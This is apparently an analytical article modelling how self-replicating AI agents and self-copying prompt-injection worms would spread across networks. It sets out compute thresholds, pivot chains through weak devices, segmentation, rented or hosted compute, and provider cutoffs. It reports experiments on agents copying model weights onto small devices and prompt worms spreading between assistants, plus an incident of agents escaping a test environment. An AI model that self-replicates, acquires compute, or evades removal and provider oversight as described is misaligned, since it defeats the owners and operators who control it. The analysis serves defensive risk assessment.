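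Later papers differ on how far the result applies. According to *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks*, May and Lloyd were the first to point out that any finite scale-free network has a threshold above zero. Eguíluz and Klemm, in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, found that a threshold also appears if neighbors of the same point tend to be neighbors of each other, as they often are on the internet. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* proves that the threshold stays at zero even if well-connected points are especially likely, or unlikely, to link to one another. That proof covers networks without such local groups, so both results can be right.

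On the measured internet map, the hubs seem to affect the threshold more than the local groups do. Eguíluz and Klemm's formula, which Chakrabarti and colleagues quote as $1/(\langle k \rangle - 1)$, would put the threshold on that map at 0.21. The eigenvalue gives 0.013, which matched the simulations.

Chakrabarti and colleagues' results also show that a formula based only on numbers of links can exaggerate the effect of hubs. The standard one, $\langle k \rangle / \langle k^2 \rangle$, puts the star's threshold at 0.0002, which is fifty times too low. It doesn't account for how the links are arranged, and in the star every link leads to the same hub.

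Hubs also help self-copying prompts spread. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, calculate that one compromised agent can start an outbreak through a channel that ten others read, even if those ten run the model that best resisted such attacks in one benchmark. Shared documents can also connect agents that have no direct link. In the larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, attacks reached 60 to 80% of assistants this way. But a hub helps a weight-carrying agent spread only if the hub can run the agent's model or act as a relay for it.

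### Connected clusters of compute hosts

Percolation theory studies how connected a network is when only some of its points are active. If few points are active, they form small, separate clusters. Above a critical share of active points, one cluster suddenly extends across much of the network. In the strict case, an agent can move only from one compute host to another that it can reach directly, so the compute hosts are the active points. A large outbreak then needs a large connected cluster of compute hosts.

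On a network with randomly placed links and few short loops, the critical share depends on the mean branching $b$. This is the average number of further links an agent finds after following one link to a new machine:

$$b = \frac{\langle k(k-1) \rangle}{\langle k \rangle}, \qquad g > \frac{1}{b}$$

The average weights well-connected machines more heavily because more links lead to them.

The condition resembles the strict threshold under random mixing, $g > 1/R_0$, but $b$ counts every available link, while $R_0$ includes only the infections an agent achieves. Some attacks fail, and owners remove some agents before those agents have tried every neighbor. A widespread outbreak therefore requires a compute share above $1/b$, and a real agent would need a larger share than this minimum.

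Two invented networks show how much the layout can change this minimum. In the first, every machine has six links, so $b$ is 5 and the critical compute share is 20%. In the second, 99% of machines have four links and 1% have 200. The average is still about six links, but $b$ is about 69 and the critical share falls to 1.5%. At a compute share of 2%, an outbreak would be possible only on the second network.

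That calculation assumes that hubs are as likely as other machines to be compute hosts, but hubs such as routers, file servers and login servers seldom have powerful graphics processors. If none of the hubs in the second network can run the model, a newly infected compute host has on average only about 0.04 further compute hosts among its direct neighbors, so the outbreak dies out unless the agent can use the hubs as pivots to reach other machines.

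### Chains of pivot-only devices

Suppose an agent can work through up to $h$ pivot-only devices in a row before it needs another compute host. The strict case is $h = 0$. At $h = 1$, an infected camera can attack other machines using the model on the compute host that infected it, but the cameras it infects can't do the same.

In the running example, with $R_0 = 5$ and $g = 0.02$, an agent on a compute host infects 0.1 other compute hosts and 4.9 pivot-only devices on average. If one pivot is allowed, those 4.9 devices also infect five machines each, adding 0.49 compute hosts and 24 more pivot-only devices. If two are allowed, those 24 devices add another 2.4 compute hosts. On a tree-like network, meaning one with few loops, the average number of new compute hosts that one compute host leads to, before the next generation of compute hosts takes over, is

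$$R_h = R_0\, g \sum_{i=0}^{h} \left[R_0 (1-g)\right]^i$$

This pivot-chain formula is an illustration. It generously assumes that an agent working through a pivot is as effective as one on a compute host and that reasoning capacity is unlimited.

| Pivots allowed in a row ($h$) | New compute hosts per compute host at a 2% share | Compute share needed for growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 20% |
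| 1 | 0.59 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 2.99 | 0.65% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 0.13% |

Each extra pivot lowers the required compute share by a factor of five or six, so the outbreak in the example grows instead of dying out once the agent can use two pivots in a row. The 2.99 new compute hosts take up to three rounds of infection to appear, so the number of compute hosts grows only about 1.5-fold per round.

Most of the mathematics already exists in work on communication networks. Cirigliano, Castellano and Timár (2023), in *Extended-range percolation in complex networks*, studied networks in which a signal degrades unless it regularly passes through a repeater. Two repeaters can communicate if they are at most $R$ steps apart. With compute hosts as the repeaters, $R$ equals $h + 1$. For one permitted gap, they derive a critical share of

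$$g_c = \frac{1 + b - \sqrt{(1+b)^2 - 4}}{2b}$$

When $b$ is 5, this gives a critical share of 3.4%. Substituting $R_0$ for $b$ gives exactly the pivot-chain formula's threshold at $h = 1$. For large $b$, the critical share approaches $1/b^2$. With 50 further links per machine, it would fall from 2% with no pivots to 0.04% with one.

Pivots help much less on a sparse network. In one network that Cirigliano and colleagues simulated, with a mean branching of only 1.5, allowing one gap halves the critical share from 67% to 33%. At a mean branching of 5, one gap cuts the share to about a sixth of its original value.

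The pivot-chain formula slightly underestimates spread when $h$ is 2 or more. It misses cases where two compute hosts are too far apart to connect directly but a third host on a side branch is close enough to both. Cirigliano and colleagues include these side routes in their equations. For a random network with a mean branching of 5 and $h = 2$, their equations give a critical share of about 0.58%, compared with 0.65% from the pivot-chain formula. This error is much smaller than the uncertainty about $R_0$.

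Loops could cause a larger error. *How universal is the mean-field universality class for percolation in complex networks?* (2025) points out that allowing one gap is the same as ordinary percolation on a network with a link added between every pair of points two steps apart. On a network full of loops, many of those pairs are already linked, so the pivots add fewer new routes. Cirigliano and colleagues' approximation for real networks, which ignores short loops, matched simulations well on two of the three networks they tried. It was less accurate on the third, a social network in which about 65% of the possible links between neighbors of the same point were present.

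The larger figures in the table call for caution, mainly because they depend on compute hosts having enough reasoning capacity. The figure of 2.99 requires each host to serve about 30 agents: its own, those on the 4.9 devices it infects, and those on the 24 devices that they infect. If each host can serve only ten, the figure drops to about 1 and the outbreak stops growing.

Nobody has measured how long such chains could be on an ordinary network. The Toronto worm's relayed requests show that $h$ can be at least 4 when nothing blocks the traffic, but a real network would block many of those routes.

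### Scattered and clustered compute hosts

All of these formulas assume that compute hosts are spread evenly over the network. To see the effect of clustering, suppose an organization has 50,000 vulnerable machines in 1,000 subnets of 50. The compute share is 2%, or 1,000 compute hosts. Each agent infects five machines, of which 90% are in its own subnet and 10% are anywhere else in the organization. It picks its targets blindly within each group. Pivot-only devices can't use the model.

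| Where the compute hosts are | New compute hosts per compute host | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, with random mixing | 0.10 | Dies out |
| One in every subnet | 0.01 | Dies out sooner |
| 20 in each of 50 subnets | 1.75 | Grows inside the first subnet |

Scattering the compute hosts across subnets makes them harder to reach than under random mixing, because an agent aims most of its attacks at its own subnet, which contains no other compute host. Concentrating them makes them easier to reach. In a subnet where 20 of the 50 machines can run the model, the compute share is 40%, twice the strict threshold of 20%.

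In the clustered case, the outbreak would still probably never reach a second cluster. Each agent infects an average of 0.5 hosts outside its subnet, and 2% of those are compute hosts, or 0.01 per agent. Even if agents took over all 20 compute hosts in the first subnet, together they would infect an average of only 0.2 compute hosts in other subnets.

Larger clusters could spread the infection to one another. At the same rate of 0.01 outside infections per agent, a cluster of 500 compute hosts would infect about five hosts elsewhere. A cluster would need 100 hosts to cause one outside infection on average, or more if the agent doesn't take over the whole cluster. An organization's average compute share is therefore a poor guide to its risk, because two organizations with a 2% share could have very different outbreaks depending on the size of their largest clusters and how many routes lead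 out of them.

Concentration also shortens the search for targets if the attacker knows where to look. *An Information-Theoretical View of Network-Aware Malware Attacks* (2008) considers the extreme case in which all vulnerable machines are in one of the 256 largest blocks of internet addresses. Malware that searches only that block would find targets 256 times as fast as malware that searches every block equally. If the vulnerable machines were spread evenly over all the blocks, choosing which blocks to search would give no advantage.

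### How segmentation works

Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the traffic between them. Its most obvious effect is to reduce the number of machines an agent can reach. If this lowers $R_0$, chains of pivots magnify the benefit, because every step in a chain depends on $R_0$. In the running example with $h = 2$, halving $R_0$ from 5 to 2.5 cuts the number of new compute hosts per compute host from 2.99 to 0.47. In the strict case, it would only halve the number. Cutting $R_0$ by a third, to about 3.3, is enough to bring the example with two pivots down to the threshold.

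Fewer reachable machines don't always mean a lower $R_0$, though. An agent that has time to break into only five machines will infect five whether it can reach 50 or 5,000. In that case, segmentation slows the agent only once it starts running out of vulnerable machines in its own segment. Segmentation would slow a conventional worm that scans at random immediately, because most of its probes would fail.

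Segmentation can also shorten the chains. If firewall rules keep cameras from exchanging traffic with workstations, directly or through other devices, an infected camera can't use a workstation's model. In the running example, reducing the longest usable chain from two pivots to one lowers the number of new compute hosts from 2.99 to 0.59.

Real firewall rules would probably break some chains and leave others intact. Let $q$ be the fraction of newly infected pivot-only devices that can keep a working connection to the model. As an illustration, the formula becomes

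$$R_h = R_0\, g \sum_{i=0}^{h} \left[q\, R_0 (1-g)\right]^i$$

| Pivots with a working connection ($q$) | New compute hosts at $h = 1$ | New compute hosts at $h = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.59 | 2.99 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 1.82 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Blocking half the connections brings the outbreak at $h = 2$ just below the threshold, even though every agent with access to a model still infects five machines. In the strict case, this blocking would make no difference because agents there don't borrow reasoning.

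Firewalls between network segments do little to stop an infection from persisting within a tightly connected segment. Chakrabarti and colleagues give an example of two equal, tightly connected groups joined by a single machine. Removing that machine lowers the network's largest eigenvalue only from 6.80 to 6.77, so an infection can persist inside either group almost as easily as before, but it can no longer cross between them. Similarly, a firewall around a laboratory full of compute hosts would limit how many machines an outbreak could reach but would not prevent an outbreak inside it. Preventing one would require restricting traffic between the hosts themselves, which is difficult if they need to exchange data for their normal work.

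A single exception to the segmentation rules can undo much of the separation. Backup and management servers often need access to every segment, which makes them hubs in an otherwise divided network. Even without a graphics processor, such a server is useful to an agent because it can relay traffic between a compute host in one segment and vulnerable machines in all the others. The formulas support Guan and colleagues' expectation that segmentation would limit their worm, provided the rules have few such exceptions. No experiment has yet tested a self-replicating agent on a segmented network with realistic exceptions.

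## Small devices and outside computing power

The thresholds so far rest on the assumptions that the compute share is fixed and that all of an outbreak's reasoning comes from infected machines that can each run the model alone. Both assumptions could fail if an agent runs one model across several weak devices or uses a model that somebody else is running. Hardware will continue to limit the spread only if these alternatives turn out to be slow, unreliable or easy to shut off.

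### A model on fifteen TV boxes

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested how little hardware an agent that carries its own model weights could run on. Their team at Anthropic bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, each with 4 GB of memory, for about $55 apiece. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that no single box could hold the model, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so each box ran a small piece of it. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly 17 words a minute.

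This complicates the division between compute hosts and pivot-only devices, because 15 machines that can't run a model on their own became one slow host. But that host works only when all 15 are online, which happens 46% of the time if each is online 95% of the time, independently of the others. The agent would need spare machines holding duplicate pieces of the model, which raises the number of devices per host.

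In another experiment, a small model with 9 billion parameters set up inference on 8 of the 9 unfamiliar types of hardware it tried. A conventional program usually runs only on the kinds of system its author prepared it for, so this flexibility could make more machines usable. Some types of hardware are far more common than others, though, so the result doesn't show what share of machines the model could use.

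The spreading experiment used eight firewalled cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The researchers planted a worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model than the other two, reached all eight machines in 4 of 5 trials. With only five trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that no other open-weight model in the test completed the full cycle.

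Two simplifications make that result hard to apply to real devices. Every target had an open port that required no login, so the agent didn't have to break in. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound for this reason. The emulated devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server. The worm had a capable model available however many devices it had reached, so the experiment did not test the hardware limit.

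Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, argued that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He also pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, which had explicit instructions to spread. The lack of agency makes little difference to an epidemic model, since anyone who releases a worm can tell it to spread. The lack of hacking is a gap in this study, but Air and colleagues and Guan and colleagues had already shown larger models breaking into machines.

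The first objection is the strongest, because no experiment has yet shown a model that both directs its own spread to small devices and runs on them. The model on the TV boxes didn't spread, and the one that directed the spreading ran on hardware other than the devices it reached. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) quotes Zhou and Freeman making the same point: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

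### What slow inference costs

At 0.39 tokens a second, writing 100,000 tokens takes 71 hours, not counting the time needed to read web pages and program output.

Smaller models run faster on cheap hardware. Saxton ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a single-board computer with 4 GB of memory that already controlled some household devices. The model processed input at about 37 tokens a second and generated about 13. A 4-billion-parameter version needed about 3.6 GB, but the board had only 3 GB free while doing its normal work. An agent trying to stay hidden on an infected device would face the same limit, because it would have to leave enough memory for the device to keep working normally.

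The next table compares these speeds. The third row is an extrapolation from Saxton's board to a similar one with 8 GB of memory, using the size of the model file.

| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second | Time to write 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB gaming card (theoretical maximum) | 27 billion parameters | 67 | 25 minutes |
| 4 GB single-board computer | 1 billion | 13 | 2 hours |
| 8 GB single-board computer (extrapolated) | 9 billion | 1.8 | 15 hours |
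| 15 TV boxes | 26 billion | 0.39 | 3 days |

A large rise in the compute share can therefore come with a large fall in the number of attacks each host can make. In the running example, an agent infects one machine a day for five days, and 2% of vulnerable machines can run the model. Suppose those machines have 24 GB gaming cards, and a new model can run on every vulnerable device, but more slowly. If infections fall in proportion to writing speed and each attack is as likely to succeed as before, the strict formula $R_c = R_0 g$ gives the results below. The long infections last about 110 weeks on average, based on Conficker's slow decline.

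| Compute hosts | Compute share | Speed compared with gaming card | Average infection | $R_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards only | 2% | 1 | 5 days | 0.10 |
| Every device alone, 9-billion-parameter model | 100% | 1/37 | 5 days | 0.14 |
| Every device alone, 9-billion-parameter model | 100% | 1/37 | 110 weeks | 21 |
| Groups of 15 TV boxes | 1 host per 15 devices | 1/172 | 5 days | 0.002 |
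| Groups of 15 TV boxes | 1 host per 15 devices | 1/172 | 110 weeks | 0.3 |

A fiftyfold rise in the compute share barely makes up for the slower hardware. Groups of TV boxes do worse than gaming cards alone unless infections last far longer, and even then the groups stay below the threshold. The last row also overstates how well these groups would do, because a group stops working when it loses a box it can't replace.

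How long infections last matters most for single devices. An owner may well notice that a gaming computer has slowed down, but few people check what a TV box is doing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, cites Kimwolf, a botnet that infected over two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. However, a spreading model would send large files between devices that don't normally communicate. Anthropic's researchers think internet providers could detect this and quarantine the affected customers, which would shorten infections considerably.

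### A doubling time of days

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on small devices to have a doubling time of days, and Stanciuc reports their estimate as a day or more for each copy. In the table's third row, where $R_c$ is 21, the number of infections would take about 27 days to double. The difference comes mainly from how much text each infection requires. At 67 tokens a second, the running example's agent could write up to 5.8 million tokens in the day it takes to infect one machine, which is a very large number for an easy target.

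If removal is slow, doubling every three days requires each host to infect another about every 4.3 days. The extrapolated 8 GB device could write about 670,000 tokens in that time, enough for six attempts of 100,000 tokens each. About one in six attempts would need to succeed, ignoring the time spent reading. The estimate looks reasonable for a 9-billion-parameter model on a device that can hold it, provided the model is good enough to succeed that often.

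Producing a new host in 4.3 days looks much less reasonable for groups of 15 TV boxes. A group has to infect 15 more boxes to produce one new host, and in that time it could write fewer than 10,000 tokens for each one.

The agent could avoid most of that writing by reusing its work. Cheap devices of the same make are nearly identical, so an agent that has broken into one may need very little new reasoning to enter the next. It would then spread much like a conventional worm, and a patch or a provider's filter could stop that particular attack. The agent would have to reason slowly again only when it met something unfamiliar.

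The Anthropic experiments provide some evidence that copies can benefit from earlier work. When small models left notes for later copies, the first generation completed the setup task 45% of the time, and the best later result was 84%. If every other step stayed the same, that improvement would raise an $R_c$ of 0.6 to 1.1, past the outbreak threshold. But 84% is the best result for one task, and an outbreak that starts at 0.6 might die out before its notes improve.

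An infection that doubled every three days would take 21 doublings, or about two months, to spread from one device to two million. Stanciuc reports that a network the size of Kimwolf, about two million devices, would have about as much computing power as 40 H100 processors, or one H100 for every 50,000 devices. By comparison, the 13,000 copies in Palisade's 12-hour projection would need about 26,000 H100s. An infection could therefore spread very widely on small devices and still have little computing power to reason through difficult new attacks.

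An infection that spreads slowly can still be hard to eliminate. As in the SIS model, an agent with an $R_c$ only slightly above 1 can persist indefinitely if owners clean devices but leave them vulnerable. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to harden systems against replicators but also prepare for a world in which they "are here to stay".

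### The forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's level in their tests by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon after. They call the date a rough estimate. As of early December, no published test appears to have shown a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer completing the whole cycle.

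In the October tests, models of that size could already do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when they had to combine them. This could change quickly, because a modest gain in reliability at each step could turn a model that rarely replicates into one that usually does. If replication takes 20 steps and the agent can't recover from a mistake, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of its attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%.

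Very small models still seem far from that reliability. Saxton's 1-billion-parameter model passed six of eight checks on following rules and using a simple tool. In one error, it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of permitted devices. A single evening's test with six prompts can't measure a success rate, but it shows how a model can follow most of its instructions and still be unreliable.

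Ahmad Osman's forecast, discussed earlier, is that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on a 32 GB graphics card about a year later. Both forecasts could be right, because Osman's is about general ability and Zhou and Freeman's is about a particular set of replication tasks. Small models can catch up on a narrow task before they catch up in general. The simplified tests also required no break-in, so a small model could meet the October forecast and still fail against ordinary defenses.

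If the forecast were met, gaming PCs would be affected before ovens. In the study, "small" means up to 30 billion parameters, and a model near that limit takes up roughly 18 GB at 4 bits per parameter. It would fit on a 24 GB card, which at least 2% of gaming PCs have, but not on a device with 4 GB. If a 9-billion-parameter model reached the same level, about three quarters of gaming PCs could run it, but it would still be too large for any one of Anthropic's TV boxes.

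### Models on somebody else's computer

An agent that sends its requests to a hosted model needs hardly any local hardware. PromptSteal, the data-stealing program described earlier, already works this way. If a worm did the same, the threshold would no longer depend on the compute share, and $R_c$ would equal $R_0$ for as long as the service kept processing its requests.

The provider's response then matters in much the same way as removal. Suppose each infected machine has its own access to the service, and the provider cuts off each machine at a rate $\kappa$. A machine stops spreading the worm when either its owner cleans it or the provider cuts it off, so

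$$R_c = \frac{\beta}{\mu + \kappa}$$

In the running example, $\beta$ is 1 per day and $\mu$ is 0.2, so $R_c$ is 5 if the provider cuts off no machines. If the provider takes an average of two days to cut off a machine, $R_c$ falls to 1.4, and if it takes an average of one day, $R_c$ falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. To do this, the provider doesn't need to find the infected machines or persuade their owners to clean them.

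If every copy uses the same account, the provider can stop them all at once by closing it, but the outbreak grows at full speed until then. At the same rates, an outbreak starting from one machine would reach about 270 machines if the provider closed the account after a week, and about 73,000 if it did so after two weeks. The machines would stay infected afterward, and the copies on them could resume spreading if the attacker gave them access to another model.

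Providers can act only on misuse they notice. *Share-Borne AI Virus* recounts an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted test environment and operated inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for days before anyone detected them. The incident shows that a cutoff within a day isn't guaranteed, but it is a poor guide to how quickly OpenAI would spot a customer's misuse, because the agents were not worms and OpenAI wasn't monitoring them. Requests spread over many accounts and several providers would also be harder to connect than a surge from one account.

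### Compute that agents pay for

An agent could also rent processors. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described a scenario in which agents earn money and use it to buy computing power for more copies. Such agents wouldn't have to find vulnerable machines with large graphics cards, because cloud companies rent suitable hardware to anyone who can pay.

Research on replication has treated obtaining resources as a distinct ability. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues designed RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks, to test four parts of autonomous replication: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, replicating onto computing hardware and persisting there. They found that none of five leading models of the time posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. That finding is now out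 of date, as Palisade's experiment with newer models shows for copying weights and starting inference, but the list of abilities is still useful. An agent can get hosts either by breaking into them, as a worm does, or by earning money to pay for them, so it doesn't need both abilities.

For paying agents, the scarcity of hardware becomes a matter of price. As an illustration, let $w$ be what a copy earns per day, $c$ what its processor costs per day, $s$ the cost of getting another copy started and $D$ the number of days before a provider closes its account. If each copy spends its whole surplus on new copies, it pays for

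$$R_c = \frac{(w-c)\,D}{s}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a copy earns $60 a day, pays $50 a day in rent and needs $200 to start another copy. If accounts last 10 days, each copy funds half a new one and the population shrinks. Accounts must last 20 days for each copy to fund one replacement. If a copy earned $80 a day, just under seven days would be enough.

A shortage of customers, rather than machines, could also limit growth. If thousands of copies offered the same service or attempted the same fraud, they would compete with one another and each would earn less. An agent that can't cover its rent can't sustain itself, however easily it copies its weights. No experiment has measured what such an agent would earn after its costs, so the formula can't yet give a realistic reproduction number.

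Renting computing power makes the agent dependent on companies that have its payment records and control the hardware. A cloud company can switch off a processor immediately, which nobody can do to a stranger's TV box. This helps defenders if the company knows which customer to disconnect, but the company has less reason to investigate an ordinary-looking account whose bills are paid.

### Why self-copying prompts need no new hardware

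Self-copying prompts spread only among agents whose owners already supply the inference, so effectively 100% of that population has the compute to run them. Their spread depends instead on how often agents read one another's text and how often they act on it.

The population at risk is much smaller than the number of vulnerable computers, but its members are far better equipped. OpenClaw had over 40,000 active instances when Zhang and colleagues tested their AgentWorm attack on it.

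Providers and owners still have some control. A provider could train its models to ignore such text or filter it from requests, and an owner can shut down an agent or erase its memory. The main version of the attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* also depends on a service run by the attacker. Infected assistants send their files through this service, which restores a clean copy of the prompt. If it were blocked, assistants would have to reproduce the prompt from memory, and they tend to summarize or omit parts of it.

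### Reproduction numbers for prompts

Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials of AgentWorm on five language models in a closed test network. A trial succeeded if the infection survived a restart, ran its planned action and passed itself on. The success rate was 63% overall, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Agents could make up to three attempts per trial, which raised success rates considerably. Kimi-K2.5's rate on the first attempt was only 22%.

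Zhang and colleagues then projected an outbreak by assuming that each infected agent contacts five others per interaction cycle. Multiplying 5 by the success rates gives 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per cycle. They label this $R_0$ in their graphs, but it counts infections in one cycle instead of over an agent's whole infectious period, so it's closer to the infection rate $\beta$.

The projection also assumes that owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle and that cleaned agents can be reinfected. The ratio of the infection rate to the cleanup rate, which is the one to compare with the threshold of 1, is then between 21 and 32. In the long run, about 95% or more of agents would be infected. If owners cleaned half of the infected agents each cycle, the long-run level would still be 37 to 58%, depending on the model. By the same equations, to stop the outbreak through cleanup alone, owners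 would have to clean about 67% of infected agents per cycle for Kimi and 81% for Minimax.

Only the success rate in this estimate was measured. The five contacts per cycle are an assumption, but even with one contact, the ratio would be between about 7 and 12, still above the threshold. The assumption that agents mix evenly matters more, because agents that share a few group chats would keep meeting the same agents, many of them already infected, and would soon run out of new ones nearby.

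A constant success rate is doubtful for one of the three ways the attack spread, in which each agent had to write the instructions out again. The wording became vaguer and less authoritative with each retelling. These chains averaged 3.0 hops in a test that stopped at five, and each further hop succeeded 74% of the time. When agents instead shared a web link or recommended an add-on package, the instructions stayed intact, and chains averaged 4.1 and 4.8 hops.

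*Share-Borne AI Virus* measured transmission in simulated workplaces and households, where users' assistants exchanged files but had no direct contact or shared memory. The estimate that each agent infected early infects 1.3 to 2.1 others comes from 12 runs. Each run had 30 agents, three of which received the attack at the start. In a population this small, later infections have to pull the average down, because even if all 30 agents end up infected, they have caused only 27 new infections, an average of 0.9 each. Averaging over only the agents infected early therefore better estimates how the attack would begin in a larger population.

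| Source | Value | What it counts | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2.0–4.2 | Projected new infections per infected agent per cycle | Five contacts per cycle, everyone else susceptible |
| Zhang and colleagues | 21–32 | Projected infection rate divided by cleanup rate | Same contacts, 5% of infected agents cleaned per cycle, 40,000 agents mixing evenly |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | 1.3–2.1 | Measured infections caused by each agent infected early | 30 simulated agents, three starting points, fixed schedule of tasks, attacker's service available |

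The values in the second study are lower largely because agents had few contacts with infected files. An assistant that read an infected file adopted the attacker's goal 69 to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18 to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected. Infections grew roughly linearly, by about one agent every two time steps. More than half of infected agents infected no others, while the most active fifth caused 69% of transmissions. The three agents that infected the most others each had more readers than any other agent in their run, which suggests that file-sharing hubs cause much of the spread.

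Both studies used conditions that favor the attack. AgentWorm's starting agent was already infected, and its test network relayed messages between agents on one physical machine. *Share-Borne AI Virus* adjusted the prompt separately for each target model, and every assistant in a run used the same model. Developing an attack that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 jobs. An attack on a population of assistants running different models might need several prompts, or one that worked on every common model, and neither study measured how well such a prompt would spread.

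Self-copying text has also appeared outside these experiments. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites an OpenAI report that prompts that could copy themselves into emails, files and Slack messages emerged while OpenAI was training its models to resist attacks. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. The paper also cites a count of 506 posts with hidden instructions for AI readers within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. These posts show that people or agents are already trying to influence other agents through text, but the count doesn't measure how many readers obeyed the instructions or passed them on.

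## How far an outbreak would spread and what would stop it

An outbreak whose compute-limited reproduction number, $R_c$, is above 1 can still die out in its first few days. If it survives, it may end before reaching every vulnerable machine. Under fairly simple assumptions, $R_c$ alone determines how likely an outbreak is to die out early and how far it spreads if it doesn't.

### The final share of infected machines

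Suppose that cleaned machines stay protected, as in the SIR model, and let $z$ be the share of vulnerable machines that the outbreak has infected by the time it ends. Each infected machine makes on average $R_c$ attacks that would succeed against a susceptible target, which adds up to $R_c z$ such attacks for every vulnerable machine. If agents pick targets blindly, some machines receive several of these attacks and others receive none. The chance of receiving none is $e^{-R_c z}$, and this must equal the share of machines that escape:

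$$1 - z = e^{-R_c z}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad z = 1 - e^{-R_c z}$$

*Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme, 2025) calls this a consistency condition. Because $z$ is on both sides, it is easiest to solve by repeated substitution. With $R_c$ at 2, a first guess of 1 gives 0.86 on the right-hand side. Putting 0.86 back in gives 0.82, and repeating this gives 0.81 and then 0.80, where the value settles.

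| $R_c$ | Infected so far when growth stops | Infected by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 99% |

The number of infected machines stops growing once a share $1 - 1/R_c$ of machines has caught the infection, but those still infected keep attacking others, so the final share is much larger. If cleaned machines can be reinfected, the outbreak has no final size, and the middle column instead gives the steady level of infection, as in Zhang and colleagues' projection for self-copying prompts.

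An outbreak would infect the same share of compute hosts as of pivot-only devices. Among a million vulnerable machines with a compute share of 2%, an outbreak with an $R_c$ of 2 would infect about 16,000 of the 20,000 compute hosts and 780,000 of the 980,000 other devices. The shares are equal because a blind attack is no more likely to hit a compute host than a camera, even though compute hosts contribute far more to the spread. Diekmann and colleagues show that when every individual is equally likely to catch an infection, only the average infectiousness matters. When both kinds of machine are removed at the same rate, compute hosts always make up a fraction $g$ of the infected machines, so that average stays constant.

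If the agents target compute hosts, so that each one receives three times as many attacks as each pivot-only device, a compute host's chance of escaping infection is the cube of a pivot-only device's chance. By the time half of the pivot-only devices have been infected, 88% of the compute hosts have been too.

According to *Mathematical models of SIR disease spread* (2016), this kind of formula requires that one individual's chance of infecting another not depend on when the first was infected or how many others are infected at the time. The formula works here if we credit each infection to the compute host that supplied the reasoning, because a fully used host supports the same number of attacks whenever the agent captures it. Crediting infections to the devices that borrow the reasoning would seem to break the requirement, since devices sharing a busy host slow one another down. The formula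 would also fail for an outbreak that relied on a fixed pool of processors, as in the Toronto runs, or one in which overloading reduced a host's total speed.

The share $z$ also applies only to machines the outbreak can reach. Diekmann and colleagues point out that an outbreak in one isolated population leaves the others as susceptible as before. A company that escaped because its network was isolated would be no safer in the next outbreak.

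### Why many introductions fail

Suppose a working compute host captures others at a constant rate $a$ and its owner removes the agent at a constant rate $\mu$, so that $R_c = a/\mu$. Let $x$ be the chance that an outbreak starting from this one host eventually dies out. The next event is a removal with probability $\mu/(a+\mu)$, which ends the outbreak. Otherwise the next event is a capture, and the outbreak dies out only if both hosts' lines do, which has probability $x^2$:

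$$x = \frac{\mu}{a+\mu} + \frac{a}{a+\mu}\,x^2$$

The solutions are $x = 1$ and $x = \mu/a = 1/R_c$. *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (Miller, 2018) shows that the smaller one is correct by following the outbreak one generation at a time. Half of all single introductions therefore die out by chance at an $R_c$ of 2, and five in six do at an $R_c$ of 1.2.

An outbreak is more likely to die out when infections are unevenly distributed across cases, but the final size of those that survive does not change. Miller simulates outbreaks with a reproduction number of 2. If the number of new infections per case varies randomly around 2 (a Poisson distribution), about 20% of introductions die out. If each case causes either three infections or none, 37% do. The surviving outbreaks infect 80% of the population in both cases. If one compute host in ten captured 20 others and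 the rest captured none, the average would still be 2, but about 92% of introductions would die out.

The simple formula also underestimates the chance that an agent relying on borrowed reasoning dies out, because the first compute host starts without any devices to serve. In the running example ($R_0 = 5$, $g = 2\%$), $R_c$ is 2 if each host can serve 20 agents. The formula then gives a 50% chance of dying out, while a rough calculation gives between about two thirds and 85%, depending on how freely hosts share devices.

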